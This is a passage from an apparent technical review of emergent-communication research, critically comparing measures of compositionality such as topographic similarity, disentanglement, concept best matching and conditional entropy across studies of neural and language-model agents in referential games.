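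Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, blame the random test sets. If agents have seen 90 per cent of all combinations, they have already seen each value with most of its possible partners, so the test combinations differ little from those in training. They therefore repeated the game with two attributes of 100 values each, but made one value, 0, rare. Only three of the 199 objects containing a 0 appeared in training, and the other 196 formed a harder test.

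They compared the original networks with modified versions using an attention mechanism that had worked well on another test of generalisation. Each row shows the average of 20 runs.

| Networks | Accuracy, random new objects | Accuracy, objects with the rare value | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91% | 0% | 0.53 |
| Modified | 98% | 42% | 0.83 |

On the random test, the two designs differed by only seven points. On the harder test, the original networks failed completely. Some of the modified networks succeeded, and none of these had a low topographic similarity, but others failed despite a high one. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalisation but not sufficient.

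The evidence for "necessary" is weaker than it looks. All the successes came from the modified networks, which had higher scores in general, so the network design could explain both the structure and the success. Another of their experiments, in which they trained receivers on perfectly regular messages written by hand, supports this possibility. The modified receivers identified 100 per cent of objects with the rare value, while the original ones identified only 44 per cent. Regular messages are therefore less useful when the receiver cannot exploit their structure, and topographic similarity does not capture this because it measures only the sender.

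Differences in the amount of training data could explain much of the conflicting evidence. Chaabouni and colleagues trained their agents on 90 per cent of the objects, but Cheng and colleagues trained theirs on only 1 per cent (5,315 of 531,441). With so few examples, the agents reconstructed an average of 57 per cent of the remaining objects, so those with better codes could score well above the rest. If nearly all agents succeed, there is little variation in accuracy for any measure to predict.

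Chaabouni and colleagues usually ran each setting ten times and analysed only the runs that learned the training data. With ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at the level they used, so their tests could easily have missed a moderate relationship. They probably would not have missed a correlation as strong as 0.83, since dozens of the 141 settings should then have reached significance. Four did, which is about what chance would produce with three measures.

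A better test would keep the network design fixed, train many pairs, and vary the share of combinations in the training data. If Auersperger and Pecina are right, the correlation within a single design should grow as that share falls.

The evidence from photographs is mixed, and researchers describe it differently. Bailey and colleagues write that a large study, *Emergent Communication at Scale*, found a poor correlation between topographic similarity and generalisation. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) cite the same study as finding a relationship, and report a correlation of 0.86 in their own experiments with photographs.

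The benefit of structure also depends on the task. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) shows that non-compositional languages can match or outperform compositional ones on some tasks. Suppose the receiver has to press one of four buttons labelled *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, and the correct button for each object follows Code 2. If the sender uses Code 2, the receiver only has to copy the message, whereas with Code 1 the receiver has to learn a scrambled mapping from messages to buttons. Auersperger and Pecina accept the point but reply that, in ordinary life, the same attributes matter for many tasks, which favours a code that names them separately.

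There is more agreement that structured codes are easier to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues found that new agents learned more compositional languages faster, even when they had a different network design. Cheng and colleagues trained new agents to imitate existing ones and found that languages with higher topographic similarity took fewer passes through the data to learn. The correlation was −0.65 for senders and −0.80 for receivers.

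### Usefulness outside the game

A structured code might also help prepare a language model for human text. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, tested this with senders trained on photographs. They saved 200 versions of the senders at different stages of training and used each to produce 15 million symbols of text. As Boldt and Mortensen later did, they trained a language model on that text and then on a small amount of human text, here Romanian or Hebrew.

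The table shows how strongly three measures of the emergent language correlated with the model's success at predicting the human language. The translation score measures how well a second model could turn the messages into English captions.

| Measure | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| Accuracy in the game | 0.672 | 0.737 |
| Translation score | 0.757 | 0.829 |

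Topographic similarity predicted almost nothing. In one setting, it peaked early in training and then fell, while the benefit for Romanian stayed high.

Yao and colleagues explain that a perfectly compositional code can be poor practice material for a language model. In Code 1, the first symbol doesn't help predict the second, because a red object is equally likely to be a circle or a square. A model trained to predict the next symbol can therefore learn only which symbols exist. Human sentences contain many dependencies between words that a model can practise predicting.

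The 200 versions came from only 20 training runs, so part of each correlation may reflect how long the sender had trained. The researchers also described the photographs by the output of an image-recognition network, and a description based on named attributes might have given different scores. Despite these limits, the result is a good reason not to treat topographic similarity as a general measure of how close a code is to human language.

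### The link with internal representations

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that topographic similarity may partly reflect how alike the two agents' internal representations are. They measured this using Bouchacourt and Baroni's method, which checks whether pairs of images that are similar in one agent's representations are also similar in the other's.

This alignment between the agents correlated with topographic similarity at 0.84. As in the earlier study, the alignment rose during training while the link to the original images weakened.

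Topographic similarity may correlate with the alignment between agents' representations because structured messages help the receiver develop representations similar to the sender's. The correlation alone does not establish this, since training could affect both quantities separately. But it does mean that a change in the game could raise topographic similarity by bringing the agents' representations closer together. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both measures.

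They also trained agents with a penalty that kept both agents' representations close to each other and to the images. The penalty raised topographic similarity but did not improve performance on Winoground, a difficult set of image pairs whose captions use the same words in a different arrangement, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". Agents with compositional messages should be good at telling such images apart. The agents trained with the penalty could also still communicate about pure noise more often than chance, so their higher topographic similarity did not guarantee that they were describing the objects.

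### Regular codes with low scores

Some codes follow clear rules but still score badly. Code 2, introduced earlier as a scrambled code, is an example. Its first symbol gives the shape, with *a* for circle and *b* for square. Its second symbol gives the colour, but its meaning depends on the shape. After *a*, *a* means red and *b* means blue, and after *b* the meanings are reversed. Someone who knew these rules could read every message, yet the code scores −0.5.

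Human languages also contain words whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Adding "not" changes a sentence by only one word but can reverse its meaning. According to Bailey and colleagues, between 9 and 32 per cent of English sentences contain a negation. They also report that *Measuring Non-trivial Compositionality in Emergent Communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) tested several measures on languages of known structure. Topographic similarity gave lower scores to languages in which a symbol's meaning depended on its context. Most of the other measures had weaknesses too, but a combination of three could identify compositionality.

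Inflected words present a further problem. The Spanish ending *-amos*, for example, expresses the first person, the plural and the present tense, and no part of it stands for just one of these. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2026), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, call this fusion. They built several kinds of artificial code to find out how such forms score. Most of the codes gave each attribute value a short string of symbols and differed in how they combined the strings. The researchers also counted how many passes through the data a receiver needed to learn each code.

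| How the code combines its strings | Topographic similarity | Passes needed to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Joined end to end | 0.63 | 4.9 |
| Interleaved | 0.62 | 4.9 |
| Joined, with strings of different lengths | 0.45 | 10.0 |
| Partly overlapping, with shared positions added together | 0.36 | 24.9 |
| One string for two attributes (fusion) | 0.24 | 29.1 |
| One attribute reorders the symbols of another | 0.23 | 20.3 |
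| Completely overlapping | 0.00 | Over 100 |
| Random messages | 0.00 | Over 100 |

Even the simplest code, which joins its strings in a fixed order, scores only 0.63. This is probably because strings can resemble each other by accident. For example, "cat" differs from "car" by one letter and from "dog" by three, although a cat is more like a dog than a car. A perfect score is therefore unrealistic for any code whose words consist of several symbols.

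The codes with lower topographic similarity were mostly harder to learn, so the measure captured something relevant to the receiver. The code with completely overlapping strings follows an exact rule, but neither the measure nor the receivers distinguished it from random messages. The fused code and the reordering code were learnable, though a researcher who saw a score of 0.24 might wrongly conclude that they had little structure.

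To find reference values for natural language, Gilberti and colleagues sampled Spanish and Arabic verbs that varied in root, tense and person. They compared these with codes that agents developed for a matching game with 42 roots and two smaller attributes. The agents' codes had an average topographic similarity of 0.25. Only one code, at 0.51, reached the range of the natural languages. The comparison is rough because verbs and emergent messages differ in length and alphabet, but it suggests that a score of about 0.5 can be normal for inflected words in natural languages.

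They also propose detecting fusion by treating two attributes as one, so that "first person, present" becomes a single value, and computing the score again. They repeat this for every pair of attributes and keep the highest score. The best merger raised the fused code's score by 0.18 but lowered the end-to-end code's score by 0.24. In six of eight emergent codes from the 42-root game, merging the two smaller attributes gave the highest score. This resembles natural languages, which often fuse tense with person but rarely fuse either with the root, as English does when "go" becomes "went".

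### Alternative measures of structure

Chaabouni and colleagues introduced two measures of specific kinds of structure. Positional disentanglement is high if each position in the message carries information about only one attribute. For each position, the analyst finds the two attributes that share the most mutual information with the symbol there, subtracts the lower value from the higher, and divides the difference by the entropy of the symbols in that position. The score is the average over all positions.

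Bag-of-symbols disentanglement does the same with each symbol's count, so symbol order does not matter. The table shows both measures for the toy codes. For topographic similarity, each object–message combination is treated as a separate item.

| | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 (compositional) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code 2 (scrambled) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
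| Code 3 (colour only) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Code 4 (synonyms) | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Free-order code | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |

Code 1 scores 0 on the bag-of-symbols measure because it uses *a* for both "red" and "circle", and only the position shows which one is meant. The free-order code gets a perfect score on that measure and 0 on the positional one. Code 3 gets a perfect score on both although it leaves out the shape, so an analyst who wants to detect ambiguity still needs H(C|M).

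The measures also give conflicting results for trained agents. Across the codes Chaabouni and colleagues studied, topographic similarity correlated only weakly (0.08) with positional disentanglement. Auersperger and Pecina found that their modified networks scored higher than the originals on topographic similarity and positional disentanglement but much lower on the bag-of-symbols measure (0.11 against 0.67). Whether one design seems to produce more compositional codes than another can therefore depend on the measure.

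In *Concept-Best-Matching*, Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024) take a more direct approach and try to translate each symbol, which they call a word. They count how often each word appears in messages about each basic concept, such as "red" or "triangle". An algorithm then pairs words with concepts, using each word and each concept at most once, so that the pairs cover as many of the counted uses as possible. The score is close to 1 if the agents have one word for each concept.

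The result includes a dictionary, which a correlation cannot provide. It also gives separate rates for ambiguous words, surplus words and concepts without a word, which show why a code scores below the maximum. But the method requires a list of the correct concepts and ignores word order. Code 1 could not get a perfect score because its two symbols have to express four concepts.

The researchers tried the method on games of the kind that Mu and Goodman introduced, in which a message has to describe a set of targets. In one game, the targets in each set had a single attribute value in common, out of 50 possible values. The table compares two ways of producing discrete words, Gumbel-Softmax and quantisation, which builds each word from a few binary digits.

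| | Gumbel-Softmax | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 18 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 92% |
| Topographic similarity | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Concept best matching | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Rate of ambiguity | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The code with 18 words for 50 concepts was less accurate and more ambiguous, but its topographic similarity was much higher. Both codes had as many distinct messages as distinct words, which suggests that each message was a single word. The edit distance between two one-word messages is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so a code can score well only by giving similar targets the same word. Code 3 gained its advantage over Code 2 in the same way.

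## Testing agents that are language models

Unlike networks trained from scratch, two language models can succeed at a referential game by using English, or by making the same obvious guess, without agreeing on anything during play. Their weights usually stay fixed, so the prompt has to contain whatever they do agree on, either as a record of earlier rounds or as rewritten instructions. Every round requires calls to a large model, so experimenters often have only a few runs of a few hundred rounds from which to work out the agents' code.

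### Keeping known words out of the channel

The usual precaution is to use meaningless symbols. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand and colleagues used strings of letters, such as *zjvx*, as the objects and let the sender write only *g* and *m*. Neither letter appeared in the objects, so the sender could not copy part of an object into the message.

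Agents can also take a shortcut if their prompts list the symbols in the same order. The sender in this experiment ended up with a code that counted in binary through its list of letters, with *ggg* for the first letter, *ggm* for the second and so on. A receiver with the letters in the same order could have guessed this code without learning anything. But the receiver's instructions listed them in a different order, so it had to learn the code through play.

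Language models also prefer some single letters to others. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), groups of language models had to settle on a shared name. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, they favoured *A* before they had played at all. When the options were *Q* and *M*, the groups settled on *M* in all 40 runs. Two copies of one model may therefore agree because they have the same preferences.

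What the agents had in common before the game could have helped them in the experiment by Talebirad and colleagues. They were copies of one model, used the letters *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, and saw the eight objects listed in the same order. An experimenter can measure this help by having a pair play many opening rounds with no history. Any accuracy above chance must then come from what the models already shared.

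Meaningless symbols are not enough if the models can answer from prior knowledge. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) wanted one agent to describe a patient's symptoms and another to reply with the treatment. In early tests, the models relied on their medical knowledge, which made the messages less necessary, so the experimenters replaced the patient with a cube-shaped alien whose treatments changed every round.

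In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) had agents invent names for computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts, which kept known words out. In each round, two agents saw the same picture and succeeded if they produced the same word. This tests whether a population agrees on names, but not whether a receiver can use a name to find a target.

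The instructions given to the models also affect what an experiment can show. Talebirad and colleagues told the sender to reuse the same message for the same object and to give different objects different messages. Their experiment therefore tests whether models can establish and keep a code, but not whether they would create one without being told to.

### Estimating a code from a short run

A language model's messages can change during a run, especially near the beginning. Talebirad and colleagues therefore used only the last 50 of 200 rounds and took the most common message for each object as the sender's code. They computed topographic similarity from the resulting eight messages.

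Fifty rounds give about six observations for each of the eight objects. Because the targets are random, on average about one object comes up three times or fewer. With so few observations, one unusual message can change the estimate.

Using only the most common message for each object can also hide ambiguity. The mixed sender from the toy example names only the colour but has two messages for each colour. If each object comes up five times, the most common messages for the red circle and the red square will differ half the time by chance, and the same is true of the blue objects. In one run out of four, the estimated code will therefore have a separate message for every object, although the sender never distinguished circles from squares.

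Talebirad and colleagues measured ambiguity with the collision rate, the share of objects whose most common message is also the most common message for another object. The rate is 0 for Codes 1, 2 and 4 and 100 per cent for Code 3. With eight objects, a single shared message gives a rate of at least 25 per cent, because at least two objects share it.

A collision rate does not show how much the collisions matter. The table gives results for four possible senders in a game with eight objects (red or blue, circle or square, small or large) and four random candidates. The results apply to a receiver that knows the code and guesses when several candidates fit.

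| What the sender names | Collision rate | Topographic similarity | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, shape and size | 0% | 1.0 | 100% |
| Colour and shape | 100% | 0.73 | 79% |
| Colour only | 100% | 0.47 | 49% |
| Each object, by an arbitrary message | 0% | 0 on average | 100% |

The sender that names colour and shape has the worst possible collision rate, but its receiver still picks the target in almost four rounds out of five. The receiver can confuse the target only with the object that differs from it in size alone, and four out of seven candidate sets don't include that object.

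### How memory changes the code

Talebirad and colleagues used this game to compare kinds of memory. Some agents saw only the last 20 rounds, some also kept a notebook, and some pairs could both read a public table that the game's software compiled from successful rounds. Each message had three symbols from a vocabulary of three, so 27 messages were possible. The results are averages of three runs, and guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

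| Memory | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public table | 82.7% | −0.002 | 25% |
| Recent history only | 66.0% | 0.347 | 75% |
| Private notebook | 65.3% | 0.000 | 25% |

The agents with the public table were the most accurate, but their messages had no measurable structure. These agents could look up each message, so they did not need a regular code. Talebirad and colleagues exclude them from their analysis of compositionality.

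The agents with only recent history had the highest topographic similarity, even though an average of six of the eight objects shared a message with another object. Ambiguity can raise this score, as it did for Code 3. One position in these agents' messages carried 0.94 of a possible 1 bit of information about a single attribute, such as colour, so the symbol there almost always identified that attribute.

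Talebirad and colleagues explain that the receiver used the candidates to resolve the ambiguity, and the arithmetic supports this. With four candidates, the best possible accuracy is 84 per cent if six objects form three pairs that each share a message, and 50 per cent if all six share one message. The agents' accuracy of 66 per cent lies between these limits.

The sender could see the candidates, so it may have used them too. In another version of the game, one sender's notebook contained the rule "Use color+shape as primary code; size only if needed." A sender that follows this rule uses different messages for the same object in different rounds, and the most common message is only one of them.

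The notebook agents were about as accurate as the history-only agents but had far fewer collisions. They seem to have struggled mainly because the sender kept revising its code. The sender sometimes reassigned a message to a different object in its notebook, which made the receiver's earlier experience misleading. A list of the most common messages doesn't show these changes. Comparing the codes from rounds 151–175 and 176–200 helps detect them, although each half has only about three observations per object.

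Three runs are too few to establish most of these differences. For the history-only agents, a 95 per cent interval for the average topographic similarity extends from about −0.23 to 0.92. The standard deviation of their accuracy across runs was only 2 percentage points, which Talebirad and colleagues take as a sign of stability. But with 50 rounds per run, chance alone would usually produce a standard deviation of almost 7 points, so some of this consistency must be luck.

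A notebook's advantage was clearer with 25 possible messages, where accuracy was 86.7 per cent with a notebook and 74.7 per cent without. With only eight messages for eight objects, accuracy averaged 54.2 per cent over eight runs both with and without a notebook. Some of these runs succeeded, while accuracy in others stayed low to the end. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that when two objects share a message early on, agents can fix this by moving one object to an unused message, which is much harder when there are no spare messages.

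### Two models from different providers

Copies of one model might understand each other because they have the same weights. Anand and colleagues therefore used models from different companies, with GLM-5 as the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the receiver. Both agents saw the message and whether the receiver had chosen correctly. The sender never saw the candidates, and the receiver learned the target only if it chose correctly.

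Both agents could see up to 19 earlier rounds. Each agent also had its own optimiser, which used a third language model to rewrite the agent's instructions based on its results. Neither optimiser had access to the other agent's prompt.

In the larger game, each object had four letters from a set of eight, which gives 4,096 possible objects. The receiver chose among eight candidates, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, but the experimenters also calculated a higher baseline. If each letter has its own block of three symbols, an object with a repeated letter produces a message with a repeated block. A receiver can then reject candidates with a different pattern of repetition, even if it does not know what any block means. A receiver using only this strategy would be right 58.9 per cent of the time.

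The table shows accuracy on 99 held-out objects.

| Instructions | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.3% | 24.6% |
| Optimised without memory | 45.1% | – |
| Optimised with memory | 90.6% | 89.2% |

Only the agents optimised with memory beat the baseline. Removing their memory afterwards did not reduce their accuracy, so the instructions must have contained the code. The original agents scored 33.3 per cent, which is well above chance but well below what the repetition strategy could achieve.

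The sender's topographic similarity was 0.472. A perfect code with one block per letter would have scored only 0.498 on the same objects, so the agents reached 95 per cent of the possible score. Without that comparison, a reader might take 0.472 as a sign of a rather irregular code.

The experimenters estimated this code from even fewer observations per object than Talebirad and colleagues had. The agents played with 462 objects. If the targets were random, most objects came up only once, so an object's most common message was usually its only one. But each letter appeared in each position in about 58 of the objects, which is enough to check whether the agents always used the same block for it. On average, they used the most common block 95 per cent of the time. Pooling objects that share an attribute is a good way to test regularity in a short run, although it cannot show whether individual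 objects have synonyms.

### A harder code and uneven results

The second game had 20 candidates and 216 objects, each with three letters from a set of six. Messages had eight binary symbols, one too few to give each letter its own block of three. The agents could still give every object its own message by treating the object as a number in base 6 and writing that number in binary. For example, if *k*, *b* and *q* stand for 3, 5 and 4, then *kbq* is 3 × 36 + 5 × 6 + 4 = 142, or 10001110 in binary.

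With the original method, the best accuracy was 11.2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing and 5.6 per cent for the baseline. When the experimenters put the sender's rule into the receiver's prompt, the receiver's accuracy rose to 96.8 per cent, so it could use the code. But it rarely had enough evidence to discover the rule. Even someone who knew the general method would need about three correct rounds to work out the details, and the receiver's memory contained an average of 1.17 correct rounds.

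The sender had a related problem, because a score of 0 does not show which agent made the mistake. In one later attempt, the optimiser wrote the correct base-6 rule into the sender's instructions. The receiver could not yet decode the resulting messages, so the rounds failed, and the optimiser told the sender never to use that rule again.

Anand and colleagues changed the setup to penalise the sender's optimiser when different objects got the same message, keep successful rounds in the receiver's memory for longer, and optimise the sender before the receiver. The sender settled on a base-6 rule in four of seven attempts. The experimenters then optimised receivers to work with successful senders.

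| Model that rewrote the receiver's instructions | Runs | What the receiver learned | Accuracy on held-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | Part of the rule | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | The whole rule | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | The whole rule | 87.3% |

The ten runs with Opus averaged about 21 per cent accuracy, but this average does not describe a typical run. The number of successful runs and their accuracy are much more informative.

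Sol succeeded in all four of its runs and Opus in one of ten, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. But the optimiser may not explain the whole difference, because the sender followed its rule for 97.7 per cent of objects in the Sol runs and 91.8 per cent in the successful Opus run.

The method's success also depended on which model was the sender and which was the receiver. In both attempts with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the sender and GLM-5 as the receiver, the sender failed to settle on a base-6 rule.

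### Reading the code in the prompts

A code stored in a prompt is much easier to inspect than one stored in a network's weights. In the larger game, both agents' instructions contained the same table of eight letters and their blocks, such as *b* = *ggg* and *z* = *ggm*. An observer could use the table to decode every message.

But the text does not always describe the code accurately. The receiver's instructions included a warning that the table was sometimes wrong. The example was the message *mmmmgmgggmgg*, which stood for *xjbk* but which the table supposedly decoded as something else. The table does decode it as *xjbk*. In one failed run of the smaller game, an incorrect decoding rule appeared in the instructions as "verified from history".

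An experimenter should therefore treat a rule in a prompt as a hypothesis and test it in two ways, as Anand and colleagues did. Applying the rule to a list of objects and comparing the results with the sender's messages shows how often the sender follows it. Testing the agents without memory shows whether the written rule is enough on its own.

### Languages shaped by people and by models

*Shaping Shared Languages* compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs. The language model was Llama 3 70B. The results for the model pairs came from the simulations in *Searching for Structure* (2024).

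Each player first learned random made-up words, such as "watopo", for 15 items that varied in shape, colour and number. The players then took turns naming an item for their partner, who had to pick it out from three distractors. They could change the words as they played. Afterwards, each player named all 27 possible items, including 12 new ones.

Pairs of people improved their accuracy from 51.8 to 79.8 per cent over four rounds. Pairs of models communicated well from the first round but did not improve. Mixed pairs reached 66.2 per cent, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

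In the final test, 84.1 per cent of people's labels were unique (about 23 different labels for 27 items), compared with 62.1 per cent of the models' labels (about 17). People's labels were also shorter and varied more in word order. The languages of mixed pairs were closer to the human ones in most of these respects, which suggests that the models adapted more than the people did.

Using one label for several items probably lowered the models' accuracy only slightly during the game. If the distractors were chosen at random from the 15 items in play, a label that covered two items would lower accuracy on those items by only about 11 points. As with Talebirad and colleagues' history-only agents, the candidates usually made the meaning clear. Shared labels would have lowered accuracy much more in a test with all 27 items as candidates.

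These differences may come from memory rather than from how people and models prefer to organise a language. The models had the vocabulary in their prompts, but people had to remember it, and they reproduced only about 10 per cent of the labels correctly after training. Forgetting may have led people to invent new labels. Giving people a written list of the labels would help separate the effects of memory and preference.

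### Success without a new convention

Agents allowed to use English can succeed without developing their own code. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe tangrams, abstract figures with no standard names. People who play this game usually begin with long descriptions and soon agree on short names such as "the batman".

The agents found the target in 95.0 per cent of rounds, compared with 99.8 per cent for people in an earlier experiment. People's descriptions shrank to about 30 per cent of their original length. The agents described each figure in detail every time, and their descriptions stayed at about 90 per cent of their original length.

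To test whether partners had influenced each other's wording, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs of strangers from the transcripts. They matched a round from one pair with a round from another pair about the same figure at a similar stage of the game. The two speakers had never interacted, so any shared wording had to come from the task or from their general habits.

People in real pairs were far more likely to use the same wording than people in artificial pairs, but among the agents about 98 per cent of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair. The agents would have used much the same words with anyone, so a researcher who looked only at the real pairs might wrongly have concluded that they had developed a common vocabulary.

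However, the measure was unlikely to detect a partner's influence on the agents, because their turns were about eight times as long as people's and almost every turn would contain some shared wording. The agents also had less opportunity to develop names for the figures. A session ended as soon as an agent revealed the target's label, and agents referred to each figure only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

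In other experiments, agents repeated the task more often, and the results conflicted. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe each of ten tangrams five times. Accuracy rose from 56 to 99 per cent and the wording became more consistent, which suggests that these agents did learn from their shared history. But the average message shortened only from 58 to 56 words.

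Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, found the opposite trend in accuracy. Their GPT-5.2 agents had to match 12 pictures of baskets in each of four rounds. The agents' accuracy fell by about 5 points per round, while pairs of people improved by 4 points. The studies used different models, pictures and rules, so it is unclear why one set of agents improved and the other got worse.

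Models are unlikely to shorten their messages unless their training or prompt favors brevity. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* found that models trained only to succeed reused whole messages, while those also trained to keep messages short developed briefer expressions. When Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short analogies, its messages became as short as people's. Pairs of a person and a model still did worse than pairs of people, so brevity alone did not give them a common way of describing the figures.

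Pressure to be brief can also push models away from English. In the alien-patient game, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues allowed either 2,000 or 150 characters per round. Some pairs could also discuss their performance between rounds, at any length. Stronger models consistently developed new codes only when they had both the 150-character limit and the discussions. They could also use these codes for combinations they had not encountered before.

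Weaker models did not develop codes under the same conditions, but they could learn an existing code by watching other agents use it. An experimenter should therefore test separately whether a model can invent a code and whether it can learn one.

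## Reading the four measures together in one study

The published version of *VQEL* (Samiei, Jamalkhah and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) reports all four measures for the same agents, so it shows where the measures agree and disagree. Its aim was to test whether an agent communicates better with a partner if it has first practised alone.

### Practising alone, then with a partner

The study's method, VQEL (vector quantized emergent language), gives each agent a codebook, a list of ten vectors, one for each symbol. To write a symbol, the sender's network produces a vector and replaces it with the nearest one in the codebook. During self-play, the agent passes the chosen vectors to its own listening part, which must pick the target from the candidates. The replacement step would normally block the gradient, but the training method copies the gradient across it, so the speaking part learns directly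 from the listening part's errors. With a partner, the agent sends only symbols. The receiver still learns by gradient, while the sender either stays frozen or learns through REINFORCE.

Each message had four symbols, which allows 10,000 messages. The agents trained with 31 distractors and took a test with 100 candidates, where guessing is right 1 per cent of the time. There were four datasets:

- Objects has 10,000 items, one for every combination of four attributes with ten values each.
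- ShapeWorld has pictures of single coloured shapes, and some combinations of colour and shape appear only in the test.
- dSprites has 737,280 black-and-white pictures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position.
- CelebA has 202,599 photographs of faces.

The experimenters trained the agents on 80 per cent of each dataset and kept 10 per cent for the test. Agents with self-play made 50 passes through the data on their own and 50 with a partner. The comparison agents made all 100 passes with a partner, using REINFORCE or Gumbel-Softmax. Here are the results for the Objects dataset.

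| Training | Accuracy | Active vocabulary | Topographic similarity | H(C\|M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-Softmax | 78% | 93% | 0.21 | 1.04 |
| REINFORCE | 51% | 47% | 0.14 | 2.21 |
| VQEL, sender alone | 82% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| VQEL, then a new receiver, sender frozen | 85% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| VQEL, then a new receiver, both learning | 86% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| VQEL, both agents practise alone first | 90% | 100% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
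| VQEL without self-play | 28% | 100% | 0.22 | 2.64 |

Entropy follows accuracy fairly closely here, but active vocabulary and topographic similarity are both highest in the row with the worst accuracy.

### A better receiver for the same sender

When a new receiver replaced the sender's own listening part, accuracy rose from 82 to 85 per cent. The sender was frozen, so the other three measures could not change.

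The effect was larger in a variant that used a different distance to find the nearest codebook vector. On dSprites, a new receiver raised accuracy from 78 to 86 per cent, while active vocabulary stayed at 100 per cent, topographic similarity at 0.09 and entropy at 0.85. The new receiver may have done better because it learned a finished code, whereas the listening part had to follow a code that was still changing. The new receiver's own 50 training passes could also explain the gain, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

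Accuracy on Objects was highest, at 90 per cent, when both agents practised alone first. The sender scored slightly worse on two measures, with topographic similarity falling from 0.19 to 0.17 and entropy rising from 0.12 to 0.14, but these changes are no larger than the variation between runs. An analyst who looked only at the sender's messages would have had no reason to prefer this pair.

In another experiment, only the receiver practised alone, and it was then frozen while a new sender tried to learn its language through REINFORCE. The receiver had scored 82 per cent on Objects when reading its own messages, but it scored 14 per cent with the new sender. Samiei and colleagues explain that only the sender's codebook matters in joint play, so the receiver's practice brings no benefit. They treat the result as a control supporting their account of why self-play works.

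That account does not fully explain the results on CelebA, where pairs whose receiver had trained in self-play and then kept learning reached only 54 per cent accuracy, against 87 per cent for pairs without any self-play. Self-play must have reduced accuracy there, not just failed to help. A further test would train the new sender to imitate the messages the receiver produced in self-play. If accuracy rose to about 82 per cent, the language was usable and the new sender had failed to discover it.

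### A full vocabulary and a failed code

VQEL agents trained without self-play used all ten symbols on Objects and had the highest topographic similarity in the table, but they found the target in only 28 per cent of rounds. Their lead in topographic similarity means little because the measure's standard deviation across runs was 0.04. Still, if topographic similarity measured success, they should have scored lower on it than the self-trained agents, whose accuracy was 58 percentage points higher.

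The failure occurred only on the Objects dataset. On the other three datasets, agents without self-play reached 87 or 88 per cent, only three to five percentage points below agents whose sender had practised alone.

Active vocabulary is a weak measure in this study because there are only ten symbols, and a sender that uses just eight of them can still form 4,096 messages. On ShapeWorld, REINFORCE used 83 per cent of the symbols and Gumbel-Softmax used all of them, but REINFORCE was more accurate (86 against 82 per cent). The paper treats full use of the vocabulary as evidence that VQEL uses the channel efficiently. The number of distinct messages, which was higher for VQEL than for the other methods, is better evidence.

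Symbol entropy is not a dependable substitute for accuracy either. In one of Boldt and Mortensen's searches, the two had a correlation of 0.57, and many codes had high accuracy but low entropy.

Topographic similarity even rose in one case where communication collapsed. On dSprites, the receiver that practised alone began with an accuracy of 91 per cent, a topographic similarity of 0.07 and an entropy of 0.40. With a new sender, accuracy fell to 24 per cent and entropy rose to 4.56, but topographic similarity rose slightly to 0.09. Ambiguity may have raised the score, as it did for Code 3.

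### Which concepts the entropy refers to

Samiei and colleagues do not state what counts as a concept, which part of the data they used to compute H(C|M), or whether the unit is bits or nats. Readers cannot infer these details from the paper cited for the measure, because Rita and colleagues measured entropy in the other direction and averaged it over training objects.

Conditional entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of concepts. The highest published entropy on Objects is 3.97, from the pairs with a frozen receiver, so there must have been at least 16 concepts if the unit is bits and more than 50 if it is nats. Each attribute has only ten values, so a concept cannot be a value of a single attribute.

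The concepts also cannot be all 10,000 objects. The REINFORCE senders used 4.7 symbols on average, which allows about 490 messages. Dividing 10,000 objects among so few messages leaves at least 4.4 bits (3.0 nats) of uncertainty, but the reported value is 2.21. With only the 1,000 test objects, the minimum is about 1 bit, which is consistent with the reported value. This argument assumes that the vocabulary count and the entropy come from the same messages.

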